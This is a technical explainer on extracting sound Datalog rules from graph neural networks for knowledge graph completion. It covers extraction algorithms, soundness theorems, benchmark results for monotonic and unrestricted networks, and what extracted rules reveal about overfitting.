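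For a longer rule, we cannot try every subset of the body, since a body with 30 atoms has more than a billion subsets. Algorithm 2 in the article instead sorts the atoms by estimated importance. It starts with an empty body and adds one atom at a time, along with the relevant inequalities and any edges needed to connect the atom to x. It tests the rule after each step and stops as soon as the rule is sound.

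Tena Cucala and colleagues propose two ways to estimate an atom's importance. One is to run the network on only that atom and the path connecting it to x, and use the resulting score. In the example, U₁(y) scores 1, U₁(x) scores 0.05, and E(x, y) scores 0, so the algorithm first adds U₁(y) together with the edge E(x, y). The resulting rule is already sound.

The other method ignores the activation function and computes each unary atom's weight in the final score directly from the matrices. The weight of U₁(y) is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1, and that of U₁(x) is 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05. The method gives binary atoms the value 0.

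Neither method guarantees the shortest rule, and they can give different results. For example, let p, q and r be 1 if x has the predicates P, Q and R, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network with threshold 1 computes the score

ReLU(p + q − 1) + 0.5 · r

The rule P(x) ∧ Q(x) → U(x) is sound. But P and Q each score 0 alone, while R scores 0.5, so the first method starts with R and returns a rule with all three atoms. The second method weights P and Q at 1 and R at 0.5, and finds the shorter rule.

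In the experiments, Tena Cucala and colleagues used both methods and kept the shorter rule. They trained two-layer max networks on twelve link prediction benchmarks, four each from FB15K-237, WN18RR and NELL-995 (a collection of facts gathered from the web). The benchmarks are inductive, meaning the test data may contain constants absent from training. The networks used the 2022 encoding with pair vertices, so the extracted rules derive binary facts. For each benchmark, the researchers used a laptop to extract rules for ten predicted facts.

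| Source | Median number of body atoms, versions 1 to 4 | Total time for ten rules |
|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | 7, 4, 6, 12 | 20–21 seconds |
| NELL-995 | 1, 4, 4, 4 | 11–18 seconds |
| WN18RR | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10–11 seconds |

The article elsewhere describes the shortened rules as having about four atoms or fewer, but only nine of the twelve medians are that low. Each median is based on only ten facts, so some predictions may need much longer rules.

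### Extracting the whole program

A rule that explains one prediction may not cover others, even for the same predicate. To describe the whole network, we need enough sound rules to derive everything it can derive on any dataset. The equivalence theorem for max networks suggests listing all tree-like rules within its limits on depth and fan-out, testing each one, and keeping the sound ones. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of predicates and doubly exponentially with the number of layers.

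Zero weights can greatly reduce the number of candidates. For each head predicate, Tena Cucala and colleagues follow the nonzero weights backwards to build one large body containing every atom that could matter. This resembles explaining a prediction, but it doesn't use a particular dataset. The search then needs to consider only tree-like parts of this body.

In one of their examples, a network has one layer, one colour E and three unary predicates. Its matrices are

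- A = (0 1 0; 0 0 1; 0 0 0)
- B = (1 1 0; 0 0 0; 0 1 0)

Only the first row of each matrix affects U₁. In A, this row has a 1 for U₂, and in B, it has a 1 for U₁ and another for U₂. The largest body for U₁(x) is therefore

U₂(x) ∧ E(x, y₁) ∧ U₁(y₁) ∧ E(x, y₂) ∧ U₂(y₂)

We can include U₂(x) or leave it out. For each of y₁ and y₂, we can include nothing, only the edge, or the edge and the unary atom. This gives 2 · 3 · 3 = 18 candidate bodies, not 12 as stated in the article. If we didn't use the zeros, there would be 5,832. Both totals include some bodies more than once, under different variable names.

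The search starts with the empty body. If a body is sound, the search keeps it and skips longer bodies that contain it, because they would derive nothing new. If a body is unsound, the search replaces it and any smaller bodies it contains with the candidates that have one more atom. The smaller bodies are also unsound, because removing conditions cannot make an unsound rule sound.

The article does not specify a bias or threshold for this network. If we choose a bias of 0 and a threshold of 2, deriving U₁ requires any two of the three conditions in the largest body, much like the earlier one-layer example. The search then returns three rules for U₁, one for each pair.

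The networks in the experiments were much larger, with two layers, four edge colours, and twice as many hidden positions as predicates. With 11 predicates and no zero weights, the largest body for a single head would have 4,005 variables. The first layer alone would connect 44 of these variables directly to x, and three options for each would give 3⁴⁴ combinations, or about 10²¹.

Tena Cucala and colleagues ran the search on all twelve networks with a limit of 12 hours. It finished for four of them:

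| Benchmark | Time in minutes | Rules in the program |
|---|---|---|
| NELL-995, version 3 | 1 | 142 |
| WN18RR, version 1 | 54 | 2,340 |
| WN18RR, version 2 | 13 | 11,843 |
| WN18RR, version 4 | 55 | 5,693 |

The article's text describes extraction as feasible for the WN18RR benchmarks, which have few predicates, but extraction for version 3 also reached the time limit. The largest program took less time to extract than two of the smaller ones, so the number of rules does not determine how long the search takes.

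Extracting rules from the network for NELL-995 version 3 was easy because its threshold was very small. A few facts were enough to reach the threshold, so the search soon found short sound rules and could skip all the longer bodies that contained the bodies of those rules. A low threshold also makes it easier for a network to derive false facts, and fewer than half of the facts this network predicted in the test were correct.

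Tena Cucala and colleagues regard full extraction from networks with sums as mainly of theoretical interest. The permitted fan-out grows with the number of neighbours that can affect the output, and each soundness test may require a very large number of runs.

A partial program may be enough in practice. In the 2022 paper, Tena Cucala and colleagues extracted only non-redundant rules with at most two body atoms. This gave between 22 and 74 rules per network for the four WN18RR benchmarks, but more than 90,000 for the fourth version of FB15K-237. On the test data, the programs' recall of missing facts was on average only 1.6% lower than the networks'. The programs are sound but not complete, so they may miss more of the network's conclusions on other data.

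### Rule learners whose rules don't match the model

Other systems also train a model and then output rules, but usually without a proof that the rules agree with the model. One example is DRUM (Sadeghian et al., 2019), which computes a score for each possible fact and predicts the fact if the score reaches a threshold. It also outputs chain rules, which follow a single path from x to y, each with a confidence score.

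DRUM and an earlier system, Neural LP, count paths in the graph and combine the results into a score, as *GLIDR* (2025) explains. A chain rule, however, applies as soon as there is one path. Suppose a model of this kind adds 0.4 to the score of Knows(x, y) for every path that matches the rule

Friend(x, z) ∧ Friend(z, y) → Knows(x, y)

If the threshold is 1, the model predicts Knows(ann, bob) when Ann and Bob have three friends in common, but not when they have one. The chain rule derives the fact in both cases, so it is unsound for the model. If we leave the rule out, we miss the case with three friends. A Datalog rule with inequalities could require three different friends, but a chain rule cannot.

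The contributions of different rules can also add up. If two rules each contribute 0.6, the model predicts the fact when both apply, although neither is enough alone. According to Tena Cucala and colleagues, papers from 2022 and 2024 showed that rules extracted from such models can be unsound and incomplete, in theory and in practice. The 2024 paper, by Wang and colleagues, also describes exactly what DRUM models can express.

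GLIDR, a more recent rule learner that is not limited to chains, also has to turn numerical weights into rules. It selects predicates in order of weight, largest first, until their combined weight reaches a chosen share of the total, and joins them with "or". The predicates it leaves out still have some weight in the model, so the extracted rules can give different conclusions from the model.

Sadeghian and colleagues evaluated DRUM's rules by asking people to read each system's ranked list and mark the first rule that seemed wrong. The annotators, who did not know which system had produced the rules, judged DRUM's more accurate than Neural LP's. This evaluation measures whether the rules are plausible, but not whether they match the model's predictions. A list of correct rules could omit a false pattern that the model uses.

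## What do the theorems say about models learned from data?

The equivalence theorems apply to every network that meets their conditions, whether we chose its weights by hand or obtained them by training. They don't tell us which weights training will produce. Take this rule:

IsParent(x, y) ∧ GivesBirth(x, y) → IsMother(x, y)

Three claims about such a rule are easy to confuse:

- *Expressibility:* some network of a given class computes the rule.
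- *Equivalence:* every network of the class computes the same function as some finite program.
- *Learning:* training on data that follow the rule produces a network that computes it.

The theorems establish expressibility and equivalence for certain classes of GNNs, but not what a network will learn from data. When pairs have their own vertices, a single layer can compute the rule by adding the two entries and subtracting 1. Another network of the same class computes the shorter rule IsParent(x, y) → IsMother(x, y). If the training data contain no fathers, both networks fit the data perfectly, and training may produce either.

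The literature sometimes blurs the distinction between what a network can compute and what it learns from data. Yu and colleagues write in one theorem that source-marked networks "can learn" every formula of a certain logic, but the theorem is about which formulas a network can compute with suitable weights. Negative results do apply to trained networks, since no training method can find weights that don't exist. Even when no weights compute a given rule, a trained network may answer many test questions correctly by computing a different one.

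Theorems about learning need assumptions about training. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) prove one of these theorems for targets like shortest-path distances. They define a distance between inputs and assume that the target changes only gradually with that distance. They also assume that a finite training set can be chosen so that every possible input, of any size, is close to some example in it. The training loss penalizes the network if its output could change faster than the target.

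If the training set has an example near every possible input and training reaches a small enough loss, the network is approximately right everywhere. For any new input, the network's output is close to its output on a nearby training example, which is close to the target's value there, which is close to the target's value on the new input. But a benchmark made by splitting an existing knowledge graph doesn't have a training example near every possible input, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches the required loss.

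### Accuracy on twelve benchmarks

In the April 2026 article, Tena Cucala and colleagues compare five systems on the twelve link prediction benchmarks that they also used for rule extraction. Two are monotonic GNNs, one using sums and the other the maximum. The third is a GNN using sums and weights of either sign, and the last two are the rule learners DRUM and AnyBURL. All three GNNs have two layers and use the 2022 pair encoding. Each test contains equal numbers of missing facts and random false ones, so a system that rejects everything is 50% accurate. The table gives accuracy in percent.

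| Benchmark | Monotonic, sum | Monotonic, max | Unrestricted | DRUM | AnyBURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 v1 | 74.5 | 77.5 | 70.3 | 65.9 | 62.9 |
| FB15K-237 v2 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| FB15K-237 v3 | 83.2 | 78.6 | 85.6 | 68.8 | 71.2 |
| FB15K-237 v4 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 73.8 | 68.2 | 73.0 |
| NELL-995 v1 | 91.2 | 89.4 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 87.5 |
| NELL-995 v2 | 73.9 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 65.7 | 76.6 |
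| NELL-995 v3 | 43.9 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 | 73.7 |
| NELL-995 v4 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 72.5 | 60.1 | 72.2 |
| WN18RR v1 | 95.5 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 85.9 | 79.0 |
| WN18RR v2 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| WN18RR v3 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 74.1 |
| WN18RR v4 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 82.2 | 85.8 |

A monotonic network comes first on nine benchmarks. The monotonic network with sums is more accurate than the unrestricted network on ten benchmarks, and the two differ only in the signs of their weights. Nonnegative weights therefore seem to do little harm on this task and may help by ruling out patterns that don't generalise.

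On NELL-995 v3, both monotonic networks do worse than a system that rejects everything. The reported figures imply that the network with sums accepted more than 99% of the false facts, and the one with the maximum about 95%. The likely cause is a very low threshold, which also made rule extraction easy for the max network. The researchers chose the thresholds for accuracy on the validation data. When measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which takes all thresholds into account, the two monotonic networks are the best of the five systems, with 84.7% and 85.6%, followed by DRUM with 75.3%.

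These figures also imply that nearly all the false facts in this test concern pairs of constants that share an input fact. The pair encoding rejects every binary fact about constants that share none, so if the false facts had linked random constants, it would have rejected most of them whatever the network had learned. DRUM and AnyBURL don't have this restriction, because they can follow longer paths between two constants.

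The ranking of the systems also depends on the test having equal numbers of true and false facts. In a real knowledge graph, false facts vastly outnumber missing ones. On FB15K-237 v1, the monotonic max network finds 58% of the missing facts with a precision of 95.1%, so it accepts about 3% of the false facts. If the test had a hundred false facts of the same kind for every true one, the network's precision would fall to about 16%. AnyBURL finds only 25.6% of the missing facts but accepts almost no false ones, so its precision would stay above 90%.

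### Tests with known rules

Nobody knows which rules, if any, generated the missing facts in these benchmarks, so accuracy can't show whether a system found them. Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, address this with a method called LogInfer, which builds benchmarks from chosen rules:

1. It takes an existing knowledge graph and picks rules of a given pattern, such as symmetry, whose bodies match often.
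2. It applies the rules once and splits the new facts between training, validation and test data in the ratio 8:1:1. The original graph goes into the training data, so a model can see both the premises and the conclusions of each rule.
3. It adds false facts that punish a model for learning the wrong rule.

For the IsMother rule, one way to find such false facts is to delete an atom from the body and apply the shortened rule. For example, IsParent(x, y) → IsMother(x, y) derives that a father is a mother, which gives a negative example. The usual method of replacing a constant in a true fact with a random one would rarely produce this case. The rules needn't make sense, because the aim is to test whether a system can learn a pattern, so the paper accepts even Speaks(x, y) → LocatedIn(x, y).

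Liu and colleagues built 37 benchmarks and tested eight systems on them. All eight did worse than they had on standard benchmarks, especially on rules with several body atoms. Doing well on a pattern didn't always mean that a system could express it. RotatE, which represents predicates as rotations, cannot capture R(x, y) → S(x, y) without also capturing the reverse rule, yet it did well on this pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that it learned both directions at once, which may have been enough for the test facts.

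In their analysis, TransE cannot capture symmetry. Its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 56.2% on the symmetry benchmark built from FB15K-237, but 98.8% on the one built from WN18RR. If TransE's vector r for a predicate is 0, its score −‖h − t‖ is the same in both directions, so it can imitate symmetry with a suitable threshold. A high score on a known rule is therefore only indirect evidence that a model computes that rule.

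### Trained networks without sound rules

We can also examine a GNN's weights, as Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) did in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* for R-GCN, a standard GNN for knowledge graphs. Their version of R-GCN sums over neighbours, uses ReLU and allows both positive and negative weights.

They first look for outputs that behave monotonically despite some negative weights. Working forward from the input, they classify each vector position by whether new facts can only raise its number, can only lower it, or never change it. For example, if a number can only fall, a negative weight on it can only raise the next layer's number. For outputs that cannot fall, the soundness test for monotonic networks still works.

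Other outputs have no sound rules at all. Take an output predicate U in a network with L layers, and look for a 0/1 input vector y₀ and edge colours c₁, …, c_L with the following property. If we compute

y_ℓ = ReLU( B_ℓ^(c_ℓ) y_(ℓ−1) ) for ℓ = 1, …, L − 1,

then the entry for U in B_L^(c_L) y_(L−1) is negative. Morris and colleagues call such an output unbounded and prove that every rule with head U(x) is then unsound, unless the network derives U for every constant on every dataset.

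As an example, suppose a network has two layers, one colour E and threshold 1. In the first layer, each neighbour with label P adds 2 to some hidden position. In the second, this position has the weight −0.1 for neighbours' contributions to U. Now take any rule for U(x) and replace its variables with separate constants, with a for x. Suppose the network gives a a score of 5 on the resulting facts. We add a fresh constant b with these facts:

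E(a, b), E(b, p₁), …, E(b, p_d), P(p₁), …, P(p_d)

Each pᵢ adds 2 to the number at b, which lowers the score of a by 0.2. With d = 21, the score is 0.8 and the network no longer derives U(a). The rule still derives it, because all the facts in its body are still there. The same argument works for a smaller negative weight, but needs more constants.

The experiments used LogInfer data with simple rules, such as the hierarchy rule R(x, y) → S(x, y) and the rule R(x, y) → R(y, x). The "super-hierarchy" data contain many more conclusions of hierarchy rules, to make those rules as easy as possible to learn. For each dataset, Morris and colleagues trained ten ordinary R-GCNs and ten monotonic ones, in which they set negative weights to 0 after every training step.

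| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, monotonic | Generating rules sound for monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, hierarchy | 98.87% | 98.75% | 100% |
| WN18RR, symmetry | 98.95% | 100% | 100% |
| WN18RR, super-hierarchy | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| FB15K-237, hierarchy | 92.21% | 97.47% | 54.05% |
| FB15K-237, symmetry | 94.03% | 98.11% | 91.4% |
| FB15K-237, super-hierarchy | 98.87% | 99.67% | 51.9% |

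Every output of every ordinary R-GCN was unbounded, so no rule, including the generating rules, was sound for these networks. The monotonic networks recovered many of the generating rules, but high accuracy did not guarantee that the rules were sound for them either. On the last dataset, they were almost perfectly accurate, although nearly half of the generating rules were unsound for them.

Soundness is a strict standard, because a single dataset can refute a rule, even one in which a constant has thousands of unusual neighbours. A network with no sound rules may therefore still follow a rule on all the data it will ever receive. Morris and colleagues name relaxed definitions of soundness as future work. However, a lack of sound rules can still matter in practice, because people use these networks on graphs that differ from the training data, where a constant may well have far more neighbours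 than any constant in training.

The experiments also don't fully match the proof, which can use any graph as a counterexample, while the trained networks receive only graphs from the pair encoder. In these graphs, the vertex (x, y) has exactly one neighbour of each colour c₁, c₂ and c₃, so we can't attach another vertex to it as the proof requires. A similar counterexample still works if the negative effect passes through the vertex for x or y, because a constant can occur in any number of facts. But the test for unbounded outputs allows any sequence of colours, so it proves that the trained networks have no sound rules on arbitrary graphs and only makes this likely for the complete link prediction systems.

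### What nonnegative weights cost

Some patterns are out of reach for monotonic networks, such as this one:

R(x, y) ∧ "y has no outgoing S edge" → T(x, y)

If a monotonic network derives T(a, b) from R(a, b), it still derives T(a, b) when we add S(b, c). Morris and colleagues generated data by mixing ordinary Datalog rules with rules under which adding S(b, c) makes T(a, b) false. In the mixture with hierarchy rules, the false facts included cases like T(a, b) with S(b, c) present.

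They also tried a compromise between ordinary and monotonic training. After each pass over the training data, this method sets just enough of the smallest weights to 0 that more than a chosen share of the outputs can no longer fall when facts are added. The table shows results for two mixtures built from WN18RR. "Sound" is the share of the generating Datalog rules that are sound for the network.

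| Training | Hierarchy mixture: accuracy | Sound | Tree-shaped mixture: accuracy | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Over 0% of outputs | 79.5% | 0% | 77.2% | 0% |
| Over 25% of outputs | 71.1% | 8% | 71.2% | 10% |
| Over 50% of outputs | 69.6% | 30% | 66.8% | 34% |
| All weights nonnegative | 66.9% | 52% | 62.7% | 50% |

The restrictions that yield sound rules greatly reduced accuracy on these data but improved it on the standard benchmarks. On the first version of NELL-995, accuracy rose from 60.4% with ordinary training to 91.9% with nonnegative weights, and the number of sound rules with two body atoms rose from 0 to 3,300. The effect on accuracy thus depends on whether the data contain patterns with negation.

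A class of networks between the two could avoid part of this drawback. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a class, which can express that a vertex itself lacks a label. It still cannot express nonmonotonic conditions on a vertex's neighbours, and the rule about missing S edges requires such a condition under the pair encoding.

Morris and colleagues found similar results in their 2025 experiments with scoring functions. With max aggregation and RESCAL, nonnegative weights lowered accuracy by two to five percentage points on three LogInfer datasets but raised it on all three standard benchmarks, in one case from 58.8% to 91%. Between 40% and 92% of the Datalog rules used to generate the data were sound for the monotonic models.

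A rule can be sound for a network even if the network learned something broader. With the scoring function NAM, 970 of the 980 possible rules with one body atom were sound on NELL-995 v1. The model derived nearly everything, so its recall was 100% and its accuracy only 53.2%.

The symmetry data provide a less obvious case, in which 92% of the generating rules were sound with RESCAL. Suppose the rule Sibling(x, y) → Sibling(y, x) is sound for such a model. From the single fact Sibling(ann, bob), the model then derives Sibling(bob, ann). In these experiments, vertices receive vectors along incoming edges, so Ann's vertex gets the same vector as an isolated one. Since the model is monotonic, replacing Ann with any other constant can't lower the score. The model therefore also satisfies

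Sibling(u, y) → Sibling(y, z)

which makes Bob a sibling of every constant in the dataset. Training hardly punished such errors, because it made false facts by changing the predicate of a true fact and leaving the constants alone.

For mean aggregation, Morris and Horrocks also found that nonnegative weights improved accuracy on the three standard link prediction benchmarks. On the symmetry data, their networks with nonnegative weights reached 100%, but the search found an average of only 0.4 sound rules per network. They call this result especially concerning, but the low count doesn't show that these networks failed to learn symmetry rules, because the search cannot find such rules under the pair encoding.

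### What an extracted rule tells us

From a network trained on NELL-995 v1, Tena Cucala and colleagues extracted a rule that is sound for the network but false of the world:

organisationHired(x, y) ∧ topMemberOf(y, x) → organisationFired(x, y)

According to this rule, every organisation fires the top members it has hired.

Other rules contain conditions that seem irrelevant. A network trained on FB15K-237 v3 yielded the rule

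wonAward(x, y) ∧ awardNominee(y, z₁) ∧ awardNominee(z₂, x) ∧ producedFilm(x, z₃) → awardNominee(y, x)

It is reasonable to conclude that the winner of an award was a nominee for it, and to require that the award has nominees. But the rule also requires that the winner was nominated for something and produced a film. The rule is unsound without these two conditions, which Tena Cucala and colleagues take as a sign that the network overfitted, learning accidental features of its training data. The network adds up evidence until it reaches a threshold, so other facts might be able to replace the film. Even if they can, the network has not learned the simple rule that award winners were nominees.

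Some rules are absurd. Morris and Horrocks trained mean networks with nonnegative weights on LUBM, a synthetic dataset about universities, and found the sound rule ⊤ → Publication(x). A network with this rule labels every student and every course as a publication. Publications in LUBM have no incoming edges, and vertices in these experiments receive vectors only along incoming edges, so a publication without unary facts gets the same vector as an isolated vertex. With nonnegative weights, no other vertex can score lower, so a network that recognises such a publication must label every vertex as one. These networks still had an average accuracy of 91.5%.

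Morris and Horrocks argue that extracted rules are still useful because they reveal faults that good test results hide. A sound rule holds for the network on every dataset, so an auditor who finds the rule about firing knows exactly which inputs will trigger the mistake. An explanation that only approximates the network doesn't provide that certainty.

Finding faults is easier than ruling them out. An auditor who worries that a credit model treats foreigners as high-risk might find that Foreign(x) → HighRisk(x) is unsound, but the longer rule Foreign(x) ∧ Renter(x) → HighRisk(x) may still be sound. To exclude every rule of this kind, the auditor needs a complete program. In the 2026 experiments, full extraction finished for only four of the twelve max networks.

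### Architectures outside the theorems

Many GNNs used for link prediction don't meet the conditions of the Datalog theorems. Ordinary training of R-GCN produces negative weights, and the original model may also take the mean over neighbours instead of the sum. The proof about unbounded outputs doesn't apply to the version that uses means, because adding more neighbours of the same kind can't push a mean down without limit.

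Attention mechanisms raise a similar problem. The survey *Knowledge Graphs Meet Graph Neural Networks* (2026) cites many attention-based networks for completing knowledge graphs. The usual form of attention multiplies each neighbour's vector by a share and sums the results. The shares depend on the neighbours' vectors and add up to 1. Adding a neighbour reduces the others' shares, so it can lower a score even if every weight is nonnegative. If all the shares are equal, the result is the mean.

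*Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses CompGCN, NBFNet and A*Net as baselines. The result for source-marked networks could apply to NBFNet only if NBFNet met the conditions for monotonic max GNNs, which ordinary training doesn't enforce.

The conditions also rule out several scoring functions, including TransE, RotatE and ComplEx, and activation functions with negative values, such as ELU and GELU. A sigmoid after the last layer is harmless, because comparing its output with a threshold is the same as comparing its input with another threshold.

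Developers who want rules with these guarantees therefore have to choose a suitable architecture and restrict its weights during training. Setting a trained network's negative weights to 0 would make it monotonic, but the extracted rules would then describe the modified network rather than the original.
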